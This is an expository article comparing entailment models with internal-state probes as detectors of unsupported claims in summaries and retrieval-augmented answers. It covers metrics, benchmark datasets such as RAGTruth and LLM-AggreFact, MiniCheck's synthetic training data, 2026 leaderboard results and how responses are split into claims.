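# Entailment models as hallucination detectors, and what they cost compared with detectors that read a model's internal states

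## Checking a response against its source: the two kinds of detector and how they are measured

Language models often write from a document they have been given. They may summarise an article, turn a database record into prose, or answer a question using passages that a search step has fetched, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Even with the right document, a model can write things that the document does not support. Researchers have built two kinds of hallucination detector, programs meant to catch these unsupported statements. An entailment model compares the text of the response with the text of the source. An internal-state detector uses the numbers that a language model computes while it processes the response.

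Take an invented source passage:

> The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931. The county closed it in 2019 after an inspection found cracks in two cables.

And a model's summary of it:

> The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931. The county closed it in 2016. About 9,000 vehicles a day had used it.

The passage supports the opening date and contradicts the closing date. It doesn't mention traffic, so it neither supports nor contradicts the figure of 9,000 vehicles a day, which may still be correct.

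### Support is not truth

Both the closing date and the traffic figure count as hallucinations under the definition most of this literature uses. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the input document does not support. A summary may paraphrase the document or state what a reader can infer from it, so "opened in the early 1930s" would not be a hallucination. They call a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material in the source (the closing date) and extrinsic when it adds material from elsewhere (the traffic figure).

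A response that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source contains no hallucination in this sense, but a correct fact added from the model's memory counts as one. The word is also used more loosely to mean any false statement, so an answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might not.

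A detector may penalise a true statement that the document doesn't support, because in many deployments the document is the authority. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer should come from the current policy document, because plans differ and change, and what a model remembers may be out of date. There is also evidence that unsupported additions are often wrong. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure is probably too high for current models, since the models tested date from 2020 or earlier, and the pretrained ones among them already added true facts more often than the rest. Maynez and colleagues thought that true additions could be acceptable in a summary.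 Evaluations adopted the stricter reading mostly because annotators can apply it by checking only the document.

Entailment is the older concept that makes "supports" precise. Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and sort the pair into one of three classes. In the wording of *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022):

- **Entailment:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true.
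- **Contradiction:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false.
- **Neutral:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis could be either.

When the source is the premise and each sentence of the response is tested separately as the hypothesis, the first bridge sentence is entailment, the second is contradiction, and the third is neutral.

In practice, annotators apply a weaker standard than "must". Under the standard definition, quoted in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), a text entails a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how crowd workers were given a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo (entailment,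 "There are animals outdoors"), one that might be true (neutral, puppies chasing a stick) and one definitely false (contradiction, pets sitting on a couch). When other workers relabelled a tenth of the pairs, they agreed least about neutral, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

Some of that disagreement has no right answer. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. The bridge example has the same weakness, since a county could close a bridge in 2016 and again in 2019. Detection work mostly avoids this problem by merging contradiction and neutral into one class, "unsupported". Merging them doesn't settle how much a reader may infer before a claim is only plausible rather than supported.

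### What each detector receives

An entailment model receives only two pieces of text, a passage and a claim, and returns a support score, a number for how well the passage supports the claim. A claim is the piece of the response that the detector checks at one time, usually a sentence or something smaller. For the second bridge sentence, the model receives the passage and the words "The county closed it in 2016". It works the same way whether a language model or a person wrote the claim.

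An internal-state detector reads the numbers a language model computes while processing text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, which encodes what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. The models used in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) have 28 to 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, so a 40-token response gives at least 81,920 numbers per layer. The usual internal-state detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to turn hidden states into a probability of hallucination.

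Attention weights are the other internal quantity detectors use. When a layer updates a token's hidden state, it mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. A detector can use these weights to measure, for instance, how heavily the model drew on the source's "2019" while processing "2016" in the response.

Most internal-state detectors use the hidden states of the generator, the model that wrote the response. This requires access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface do not normally give. Rathmayr and colleagues instead run the source, the question and the finished response through a second model, which they call an observer, and probe its hidden states.

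Using an observer makes the two kinds of detector more alike than they first appear, because an entailment model is also a neural network with hidden states and also judges a response it did not write. The difference is that an entailment model outputs only the verdict it was trained to give, while a probe can use all the numbers in the observer's hidden states. Much of the case for internal-state detectors depends on whether those numbers carry information that the verdict loses, which has to be tested empirically.

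### Scores, thresholds and rare errors

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. Count a hallucinated item as a positive. Each item is then a true positive (TP, a hallucination flagged), a false negative (FN, a hallucination missed), a false positive (FP, a supported item flagged) or a true negative (TN, a supported item passed). The common measures follow:

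$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated items and its accuracy on supported ones. Plain accuracy can be very misleading. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) reports that BLEU, a crude measure of word overlap, reached 89.8% accuracy on one set of summaries and 18.5% on another. In those sets, 89.8% and 18.4% of the summaries, respectively, are inconsistent with their source, so BLEU was evidently flagging nearly everything at the threshold it had been given. Its balanced accuracy would have been near 50% on both sets, the same as guessing.

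AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the threshold altogether. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated item as more suspect than a random supported one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{hallucinated}}) > s(x_{\text{supported}})\big)$$

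Here $s$ is the suspicion score, and ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC makes it easy to compare detectors whose scores run on different scales, but a deployed detector also needs a threshold, and a good threshold can be hard to find even for a detector that ranks responses well. Opitz compared eleven scoring methods on nine datasets, setting the threshold for each dataset using the other eight. A large entailment model had the highest average AUROC (81.5 out of 100), and a method based on question answering came third (80.7), but the question-answering method had the highest accuracy. The entailment model's scores clustered at the two extremes, which Opitz suspects makes it harder to find a threshold that works on new data.

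Papers also set thresholds differently. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve consistency measures, tunes them on a dataset's development data when there is any. *HalluScan* (2026) picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on a validation set, and Rathmayr and colleagues leave it at 0.5. The difference between an F1 of 0.75 in one paper and 0.80 in another may be due only to how each set its threshold.

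The measure that users feel most directly is precision, and it depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. Suppose that 5% of claims are unsupported and that a detector is right on 80% of the unsupported claims and 80% of the supported ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are unsupported, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 supported claims. That makes 230 alarms, of which 40 are correct, or about 17%. The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

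| Share of items unsupported | Alarms that are correct | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At a 5% error rate, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 4%, while still catching 80% of the errors, for even half of its alarms to be correct.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe has an F1 of 0.763 on test data where 35% of responses are hallucinated, and about 0.40 on responses from two generators that hallucinate roughly 10% of the time. Going by the table, the lower hallucination rate alone would account for most of that drop.

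The problem gets worse as the unit of checking shrinks, because a response with one bad phrase consists mostly of good tokens. In the main dataset of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), only 2.4% of tokens begin a hallucinated span. The study therefore uses the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance level equals the base rate, here 0.024. Its detector scores 0.362, which is far better than chance but still means many false alarms.

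### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

Much of the evidence on both kinds of detector comes from two datasets. For one of them, *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs to six language models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) and collected 17,790 responses. The tasks were answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a business from a structured record, and summarising news. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review settled large disagreements. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

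Each marked span is labeled as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either evident or subtle. One source passage gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the time for the best ultrasound pictures, and 20 to 32 weeks for good ones. A response gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, which is an evident conflict, though a hurried reader could easily miss it. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts. Additions that might be true still count as hallucinations, but they have an extra tag so that users of the data can choose not to count them.

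Overall, 43.1% of the responses contain at least one hallucination, but the rate varies by generator, from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B in the 2,700-response test split. This variation inflates any AUROC computed over all six generators together, because a detector can raise its score just by ranking Mistral's responses as more suspect than GPT-4's. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe scores 0.894 on the pooled responses and 0.857 when they compute AUROC for each generator separately and average the results.

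RAGTruth is valuable because its errors arose naturally. Some benchmarks prompt a model to hallucinate on purpose, which produces errors that are much easier to spot. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, one such benchmark, but only 66–69% on natural hallucinations. Word-level human labels are also scarce. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to score individual tokens. To cover newer generators, *LEMON* (2026) had to use labels from another language model, which tended to flag too much.

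The human labels also miss many errors. When annotators went over 408 of the test responses again, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then rechecked the whole evaluation split and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels had marked. Their exact figure deserves some caution, because they used a language model to choose which responses to re-examine and were testing their own detector on the revised labels, but the undercount itself seems clear. When a detector correctly flags an unmarked error, the flag is counted as a false positive, so precision measured on the original labels is probably too low. Recall is probably too high, if the errors that annotators missed are also harder for detectors to catch.

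LLM-AggreFact, introduced in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), combines ten existing datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. Each item is a document, a claim and a label of supported or unsupported. Most of the claims are sentences from recent generators, and the documents include news, Wikipedia, meeting transcripts and web pages. The main score is balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets, using a fixed threshold, normally 0.5, that is not tuned for each dataset.

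The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now lists eleven datasets, including the newly added RAGTruth. Good results on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth are therefore not fully independent, and a detector trained on RAGTruth has an advantage on one of the eleven datasets.

The two datasets also differ in how well they suit each kind of detector. Both store only text, but four of RAGTruth's six generators have downloadable weights, so a researcher can run each of their responses back through the model that wrote it and record the hidden states. LLM-AggreFact's claims come from a mixture of summarisers, chat models, search engines and, in one dataset, human writers. An entailment model can score all of these claims, but a detector that needs the generator's hidden states cannot.

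## How an entailment model scores a claim, and what it learns from

An entailment model is usually a transformer, the same kind of neural network as the language models it checks, but often much smaller. To check a claim, the software joins the source and the claim into one sequence of tokens, with a marker between them. Attention then lets the hidden states of the claim's tokens include information from the source. In the bridge example, the hidden state for "2016" can include information from "closed" and "2019" in the passage.

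Joining the texts takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the source again for every claim. An older design avoided this by turning each text separately into one list of numbers and comparing the two lists. But the model then had to compress the whole passage without any information about which detail mattered to the claim, so it could easily miss a single wrong year.

### From text to a support score

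After the last layer, the model takes one hidden state that represents the pair as a whole, typically the one at the start of the sequence. A final layer turns it into three numbers, called logits, one for each of the classes entailment (E), neutral (N) and contradiction (C). The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

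The entailment probability $p_E$ is the support score. Here are invented logits for the three bridge claims, and for a fourth claim that a reader would have to infer from the cracked cables:

| Claim | Logits (E, N, C) | $p_E$ | $p_N$ | $p_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931 | 4.0, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The county closed it in 2016 | −1.0, 0.4, 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
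| About 9,000 vehicles a day had used it | 0.2, 2.6, −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| The county closed it for safety reasons | 1.2, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction merges them into a single "unsupported" class with probability $1-p_E$. The wrong closing date has a 98% chance of being unsupported and the traffic figure 92%, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags both.

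The fourth claim shows that merging classes can change a verdict. Entailment is the most likely of the three classes, so a detector that picks the top class would pass the claim. But the other two classes add up to 0.53, so a detector that requires a support score above 0.5 would flag it. Two papers that use the same model can therefore disagree about borderline inferences if their detectors use different decision rules.

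Many newer detectors learn the merged classes directly and have only two outputs. Nothing is lost mathematically, since the three-class score is already a two-class score in disguise:

$$p_E = \sigma\big(z_E - \log(e^{z_N}+e^{z_C})\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A two-output model learns the quantity inside the brackets as a single number, so it can't distinguish a claim that contradicts the source from one that adds to it. That distinction matters to a user who would tolerate the added traffic figure but not the wrong date. Tang and colleagues use two classes in their MiniCheck models, having dropped the contradiction class because contradictions are rare in their benchmark.

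Commercial detectors work the same way. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, scores summaries from 0 to 1 with its HHEM model and counts those below 0.5 as hallucinations. Tang and colleagues score a claim against each candidate document and keep the highest score, so the claim needs support from only one document.

Training sets the weights that produce these logits. For each training pair, it computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If annotators had labelled the fourth claim as supported, its loss would be $-\log 0.47 \approx 0.75$, and the adjustment would raise its entailment logit relative to the other two. The model learns what counts as support only from the labelled pairs, including how much a reader may infer, how many facts a claim may contain and how far apart the evidence may lie.

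### Why sentence pairs were poor preparation for summaries

The first large training sets consisted of short pairs like the photo captions described earlier. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke et al., 2019) tested whether models trained on such pairs could choose the most accurate of several candidate summaries. The models did poorly, even though they scored well on test pairs similar to their training data.

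When a model checks a summary instead of a caption pair, the premise is a whole article rather than one sentence, and the claim often contains more than one fact. Tang and colleagues typically found two to four in the claims of LLM-AggreFact. A crowd worker asked for a false caption invents a different scene, such as pets on a couch instead of dogs in a field, while a summariser tends to get one detail wrong in a sentence that otherwise matches the article. A model can detect an invented scene from how little the two texts have in common, but that doesn't help it detect a single wrong detail. Hypotheses written by people also contain accidental clues to their labels, so a model can sometimes predict the label without using the premise.

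Researchers responded in three ways over the next few years. *SummaC* (Laban et al., 2022) kept the sentence-level models but changed their input. It scores every sentence of the summary against every sentence of the document, so the pairs are always about as long as those the model was trained on. The simpler version keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. A second version trains a small extra layer to turn the full distribution of scores into one number.

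The *TRUE* study, also from 2022, converted existing datasets to a single yes-or-no question about consistency to compare measures on a common test. It found that large entailment models were among the strongest measures, even when they were given the whole document at once. AlignScore, by Zha and colleagues (2023), broadened the training data by recasting examples from several tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection, as one question about whether the first text supports the second. This produced 4.7 million training examples for a model with 355 million parameters.

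LLM-AggreFact later tested all of these on the same text from newer generators, and larger models did not always score higher. An 11-billion-parameter model from the TRUE team, trained on about 1.7 million ordinary entailment pairs, had a balanced accuracy of 61.0%. The simpler version of SummaC, with 60 million parameters, reached 67.9%, and AlignScore reached 70.4%.

The big entailment model scored 87.2% on REVEAL, a dataset of single steps from chains of reasoning, almost level with GPT-4's 87.8%. On the two sets of news summaries, it scored 54.6% and 52.3%, barely better than guessing. These results fit fairly well with the explanation above, that ordinary entailment data seems to prepare a model much better for claims that make one point than for summary sentences that make several.

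The benchmark's fixed threshold may explain some of the low scores, but it can't be the main reason for the gap, because Tang and colleagues got a similar overall picture when they repeated the comparison with tuned thresholds. With the fixed threshold, SummaC's trained version scored only 62.1%, below the simpler version, although it had done better than the simpler version in its developers' tests, which tuned a threshold for each dataset.

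### How MiniCheck's training data is made

Tang and colleagues concluded that the existing detectors didn't check every fact in a claim and struggled when the evidence for a fact lay in more than one sentence. One of their examples is a transcript in which two speakers discuss airlines. A summary of it reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, because the airlines and the experts each have a view on weather and on labour. The expert in the transcript agrees with the airlines about weather and disagrees only about labour. So three of the four facts hold, and finding the false one requires connecting remarks by two speakers.

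Annotated errors of this kind are scarce and expensive, so the team generated training pairs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used two methods.

The first method starts with a human-written claim and builds documents around it. An invented example is "The Harwick Bridge is older than the town hall and closed while Ann Reed led the county council."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Here fact A is that the bridge is older than the town hall, and fact B is that it closed while Reed led the council.
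2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For fact A these could be "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The town hall opened in 1950". For fact B, one sentence gives the year the bridge closed and the other gives Reed's years in office.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
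4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. A document with no date for the town hall should no longer support fact A.
5. The team pairs every document with every combination of the facts and labels each pair.

For the invented claim, three of the documents would give these labels:

| Document | Fact A | Fact B | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | supported | supported | supported |
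| Town hall's date left out | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| Reed's years left out | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

The table shows why the method works for training. The same claim is supported in one row and unsupported in another, so a model can't learn to guess the label from the claim alone. The documents are nearly identical, so counting shared words doesn't help much. The model can reliably reduce the loss only by checking each fact and combining the two sentences behind it.

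The method also produces many training pairs from each claim. A claim with $l$ facts has $2l$ sentences that can be left out, which gives up to $2l+1$ documents, and $2^l-1$ combinations of facts to test against each document. Two facts yield up to 15 pairs and three facts up to 49. Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support for a fact, so GPT-4 checks whether the remaining sentence of the pair, together with the claim's other facts, still supports it. If it does, the method discards the document.

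Documents produced this way are artificial, so the second method starts from real ones. The team cuts a document into three parts of about equal length, and GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each. The team assumes that a strong model rarely makes mistakes when summarising such short text. The method then splits the summaries into atomic facts, deletes one sentence of the source text at a time, and checks which facts are no longer supported. For example, deleting the second sentence of the bridge passage removes the support for the closing date but not for the opening date. A combination of facts counts as supported only if every fact in it is still supported after the deletion.

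The last step tests each summary against the other two parts of the same document. Writers often repeat important information in different words, so these parts may support some of the summary's facts less directly. The resulting pairs are harder than the originals.

Together the two methods produced about 14,000 pairs, with documents averaging under 200 words. The team also trained two of its three models on 21,000 pairs from ANLI, an entailment dataset whose writers tried to create examples that existing models would get wrong. The team chose pairs that those models did get wrong, and relabelled both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "unsupported". Adding more ANLI pairs didn't help.

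The labels in the synthetic data come from language models, and Tang and colleagues didn't formally measure how many are wrong. In one sense, MiniCheck is a small model trained to imitate GPT-4. But for the labels, GPT-4 only has to judge one fact against a sentence or two, or against a short passage, and the construction method turns those easy judgments into labels for harder pairs. That is probably how a model with 770 million parameters could perform nearly as well as GPT-4.

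### The 2024 results

The main comparison used the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact. It included GPT-4 as a prompted judge, which is a general language model given a written prompt to check whether the document supports the claim.

| Detector | Parameters | Training pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on mixed entailment data | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% |
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% |
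| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% |
| AlignScore with MiniCheck data added | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | none for this task | 75.3% |

The two Flan-T5 models give the most informative comparison because they start from the same pretrained network. The one trained on MiniCheck's mixture scores 13 points higher, with about a fifth as many examples. In the AlignScore rows, the same synthetic data adds only about two points to a model that had already learned from millions of varied pairs. So the data helps much more when the alternative is ordinary entailment pairs than when it is an already broad mixture.

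MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched the average accuracy of GPT-4, which cost more than 400 times as much to run. MiniCheck-FT5 checked whole sentences, without first splitting them into atomic facts. Its accuracy ranged from 59.0% on ExpertQA, where experts wrote the questions, to 86.2% on REVEAL. Detectors with similar averages can still differ considerably on individual datasets. GPT-4 was well ahead on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite (80.4% against 72.2%), but well behind on ClaimVerify, which comes from search engines' answers (67.6% against 74.6%).

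Later that year, the company Bespoke Labs trained a larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its training data was synthetic, generated with Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, through a process the company hasn't published. The model ranked first on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers credited the data. It beat much larger general models, which shows that specialised training helps. But it is unclear how much of its improvement over MiniCheck-FT5 came from the data, because it is also nine times the size of that model.

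*HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average of 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Comparing this with MiniCheck-FT5's 74.7% slightly overstates the progress, because only the 77.4% includes RAGTruth, on which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 84.0%. Its average on the original ten datasets is 76.8%.

In 2025, specialised detectors were still competitive with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested several reasoning models on claims from the same family of datasets. With its eleven datasets weighted equally, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 87.0, MiniCheck 85.8, o1 84.4 and GPT-4o 83.7. These scores are far above those on the leaderboard and are on a different scale, so only their order matters here.

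### The leaderboard in November 2026

The top of the leaderboard has since changed hands. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the six highest averages as of 15 November 2026:

| Model | Company | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
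| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | undisclosed | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | undisclosed | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% |

All six are decision models, which take a question with a fixed set of allowed answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The model card for Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, an earlier member of the Nimble series, describes a small set of weights added to Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model. When the question is whether a document supports a claim, a decision model does the same job as an entailment model, and its probability for "yes" is a support score. Decision models differ from earlier entailment models mainly in the size of the underlying network and the range of questions they can answer.

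Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, averages 79.51%. It sends questions about each part of a claim to two decision models. Unless both confidently rate the claim as supported, it also sends the questions to a general frontier model. It counts a contradiction only when two of the models agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they froze it before running the test, ran each claim once and released the predictions. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the result is a tie with nimble-v4-max. The top five are only one point apart, so the interval is also a good reason to ignore their order.

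Progress since 2024 looks modest and uneven when the scores are set out by dataset:

| Dataset | GPT-4 (2024) | MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 66.7 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 76.5 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 71.4 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 79.9 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
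| WiCE | 80.4 | 72.2 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
| REVEAL | 87.8 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | 67.6 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 79.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | 59.2 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | 83.1 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| **Average of these ten** | **75.3** | **74.7** | **76.8** | **78.4** |
| RAGTruth | – | – | 84.0 | 90.5 |

On the ten original datasets, the 2026 leader scores 3.7 points higher than MiniCheck-FT5, a small model from 2024, and WiCE accounts for about 40% of that gain. MiniCheck-FT5 still scores higher than the leader on AggreFact-CNN, which pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences. However, only 57 of the dataset's 558 claims are unsupported, so a handful of verdicts can move the result by several points. GauntletScore reaches 76.5% on AggreFact-CNN, partly because it checks these summaries one sentence at a time.

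On ExpertQA, unlike the other datasets, a 770-million-parameter detector, GPT-4 and the best systems of 2026 all score about 60%. Because such different models get similar scores, the labels or the documents are a more likely cause than the difficulty of the reasoning, and further gains on that dataset may not mean much. Contamination, on the other hand, could inflate scores. The test labels have been public for years, and Hobbs and Hinson note that any system on the leaderboard may have been trained on them.

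### What equal averages hide

General frontier models are no longer clearly better than specialised detectors on this benchmark, or clearly worse. Hobbs and Hinson ran one, which they don't name, on a sample of 2,992 test claims. It scored 79.6%, against 78.7% and 77.8% for the two decision models in their system. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev on 495 claims from the development data and got 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference far too small for a sample of that size to resolve. (The same version of Jev has 78.7% on the full leaderboard, so scores from the small sample shouldn't be set beside leaderboard averages.)

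The errors differ much more than the averages do. In Hobbs and Hinson's sample, the frontier model passed about 80% of the supported claims and caught about 80% of the unsupported ones. The two decision models passed about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Do Rosario and Atef found the same tendency, with Jev passing 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra 14.1%. All four researchers work for companies in this business, but neither result favors the cheaper kind of model.

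Part of the difference may simply reflect where the threshold is set. A decision model returns a probability, so its user can require 0.7 instead of 0.5 and catch more unsupported claims, but also raise more false alarms. GPT-6 Astra returned only a verdict, and OpenAI's interface doesn't expose the probabilities behind it, so a user who wants a stricter or more lenient judge has to reword the prompt, with uncertain results. An adjustable score seems to me a more lasting advantage of entailment models than a point or two of accuracy.

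The base-rate problem is clear on RAGTruth, which supplies 16,371 of the benchmark's 29,320 test claims. Annotators marked fewer than 8% of these claims as unsupported. GauntletScore flags 90.8% of the unsupported claims and passes 84.9% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. But that means about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so only a third of its flags are correct. One of the decision models it uses has a lower balanced accuracy on the same claims, 85.8%, but nearly half of its flags are correct. The true share of correct flags is probably somewhat higher for both, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors.

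Other results suggest that whether an entailment model matches a large general model depends on the kind of claim. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 68.4% on the paper's new benchmark, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general model, reached 89.0%. The gap was smaller on FRANK, an older set of summaries, where MiniCheck reached 70.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 78.2%.

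More training data of the right kind can close part of a gap like this. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a version of the same MiniCheck model retrained on synthetic claims about financial documents. Its F1 rose from 67.3% to 86.4% on test data made by the same process. On two outside financial datasets, F1 rose less, from 59.7% to 70.5% and from 53.1% to 60.7%. The outside results better indicate what a user would gain, because the score on the synthetic test data partly reflects how well the model learned patterns specific to the process that generated it.

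Entailment models are also used to measure how often language models hallucinate, and their errors are harder to notice in that role. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe how Vectara has used HHEM to publish hallucination rates since 2023, and how the limitations of current detectors led the company to develop a second benchmark. HHEM is still in use, and Hobbs and Hinson quote rates from Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, including 5.6% for GPT-4.1 and 12.1% for the much newer Gemini 4 Argon. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries would give a flawless model a hallucination rate of 5%, so the detector's own mistakes could account for most of the rate reported for a model near the low end of the table.

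## Splitting a response into claims and combining the verdicts

A detector can check a response as a whole, one sentence at a time, or one atomic claim at a time. An atomic claim states a single fact. Suppose a model writes this about the invented Harwick Bridge:

> The county closed it in 2019 after an inspection found cracks in three cables.

The source passage mentions two cracked cables rather than three, so the sentence is unsupported. A low score for the sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. Splitting the sentence gives three atomic claims: "The county closed the Harwick Bridge in 2019", "An inspection found cracks in three of the bridge's cables" and "The closure came after the inspection". Only the second is unsupported.

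Checking smaller units also keeps correct text from diluting an error. The score for a whole response often depends on how well it matches the source overall, even though one unsupported detail should be enough to make the score low. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) gave an ordinary entailment model whole news articles and whole summaries. It caught only 52% of the hallucinated summaries, although 83% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated.

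Some models can check several sentences or claims in a single run. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a transcript and its entire summary, and asked for a verdict on every sentence at once. Balanced accuracy on two sets of dialogue summaries was 72.3% and 79.7%, compared with 71.4% and 79.9% when GPT-4 judged the sentences one by one. But an entailment model that outputs a single support score has to run once per claim.

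### What a split can lose

Most systems prompt a language model to split the response, and the model makes mistakes. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) looked at cases where a checker was right about the original text but wrong after it was split. The paper found four kinds of splitting mistake: leaving out necessary context, leaving a reference vague, cutting a simple fact into redundant pieces, and changing the meaning.

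One of their examples is a response about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The response ends with the statement that the aircraft's success will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. One splitting method turned part of that sentence into "One factor is its performance in combat situations". On its own, that claim doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. Another method, designed to keep only verifiable claims, dropped the sentence.

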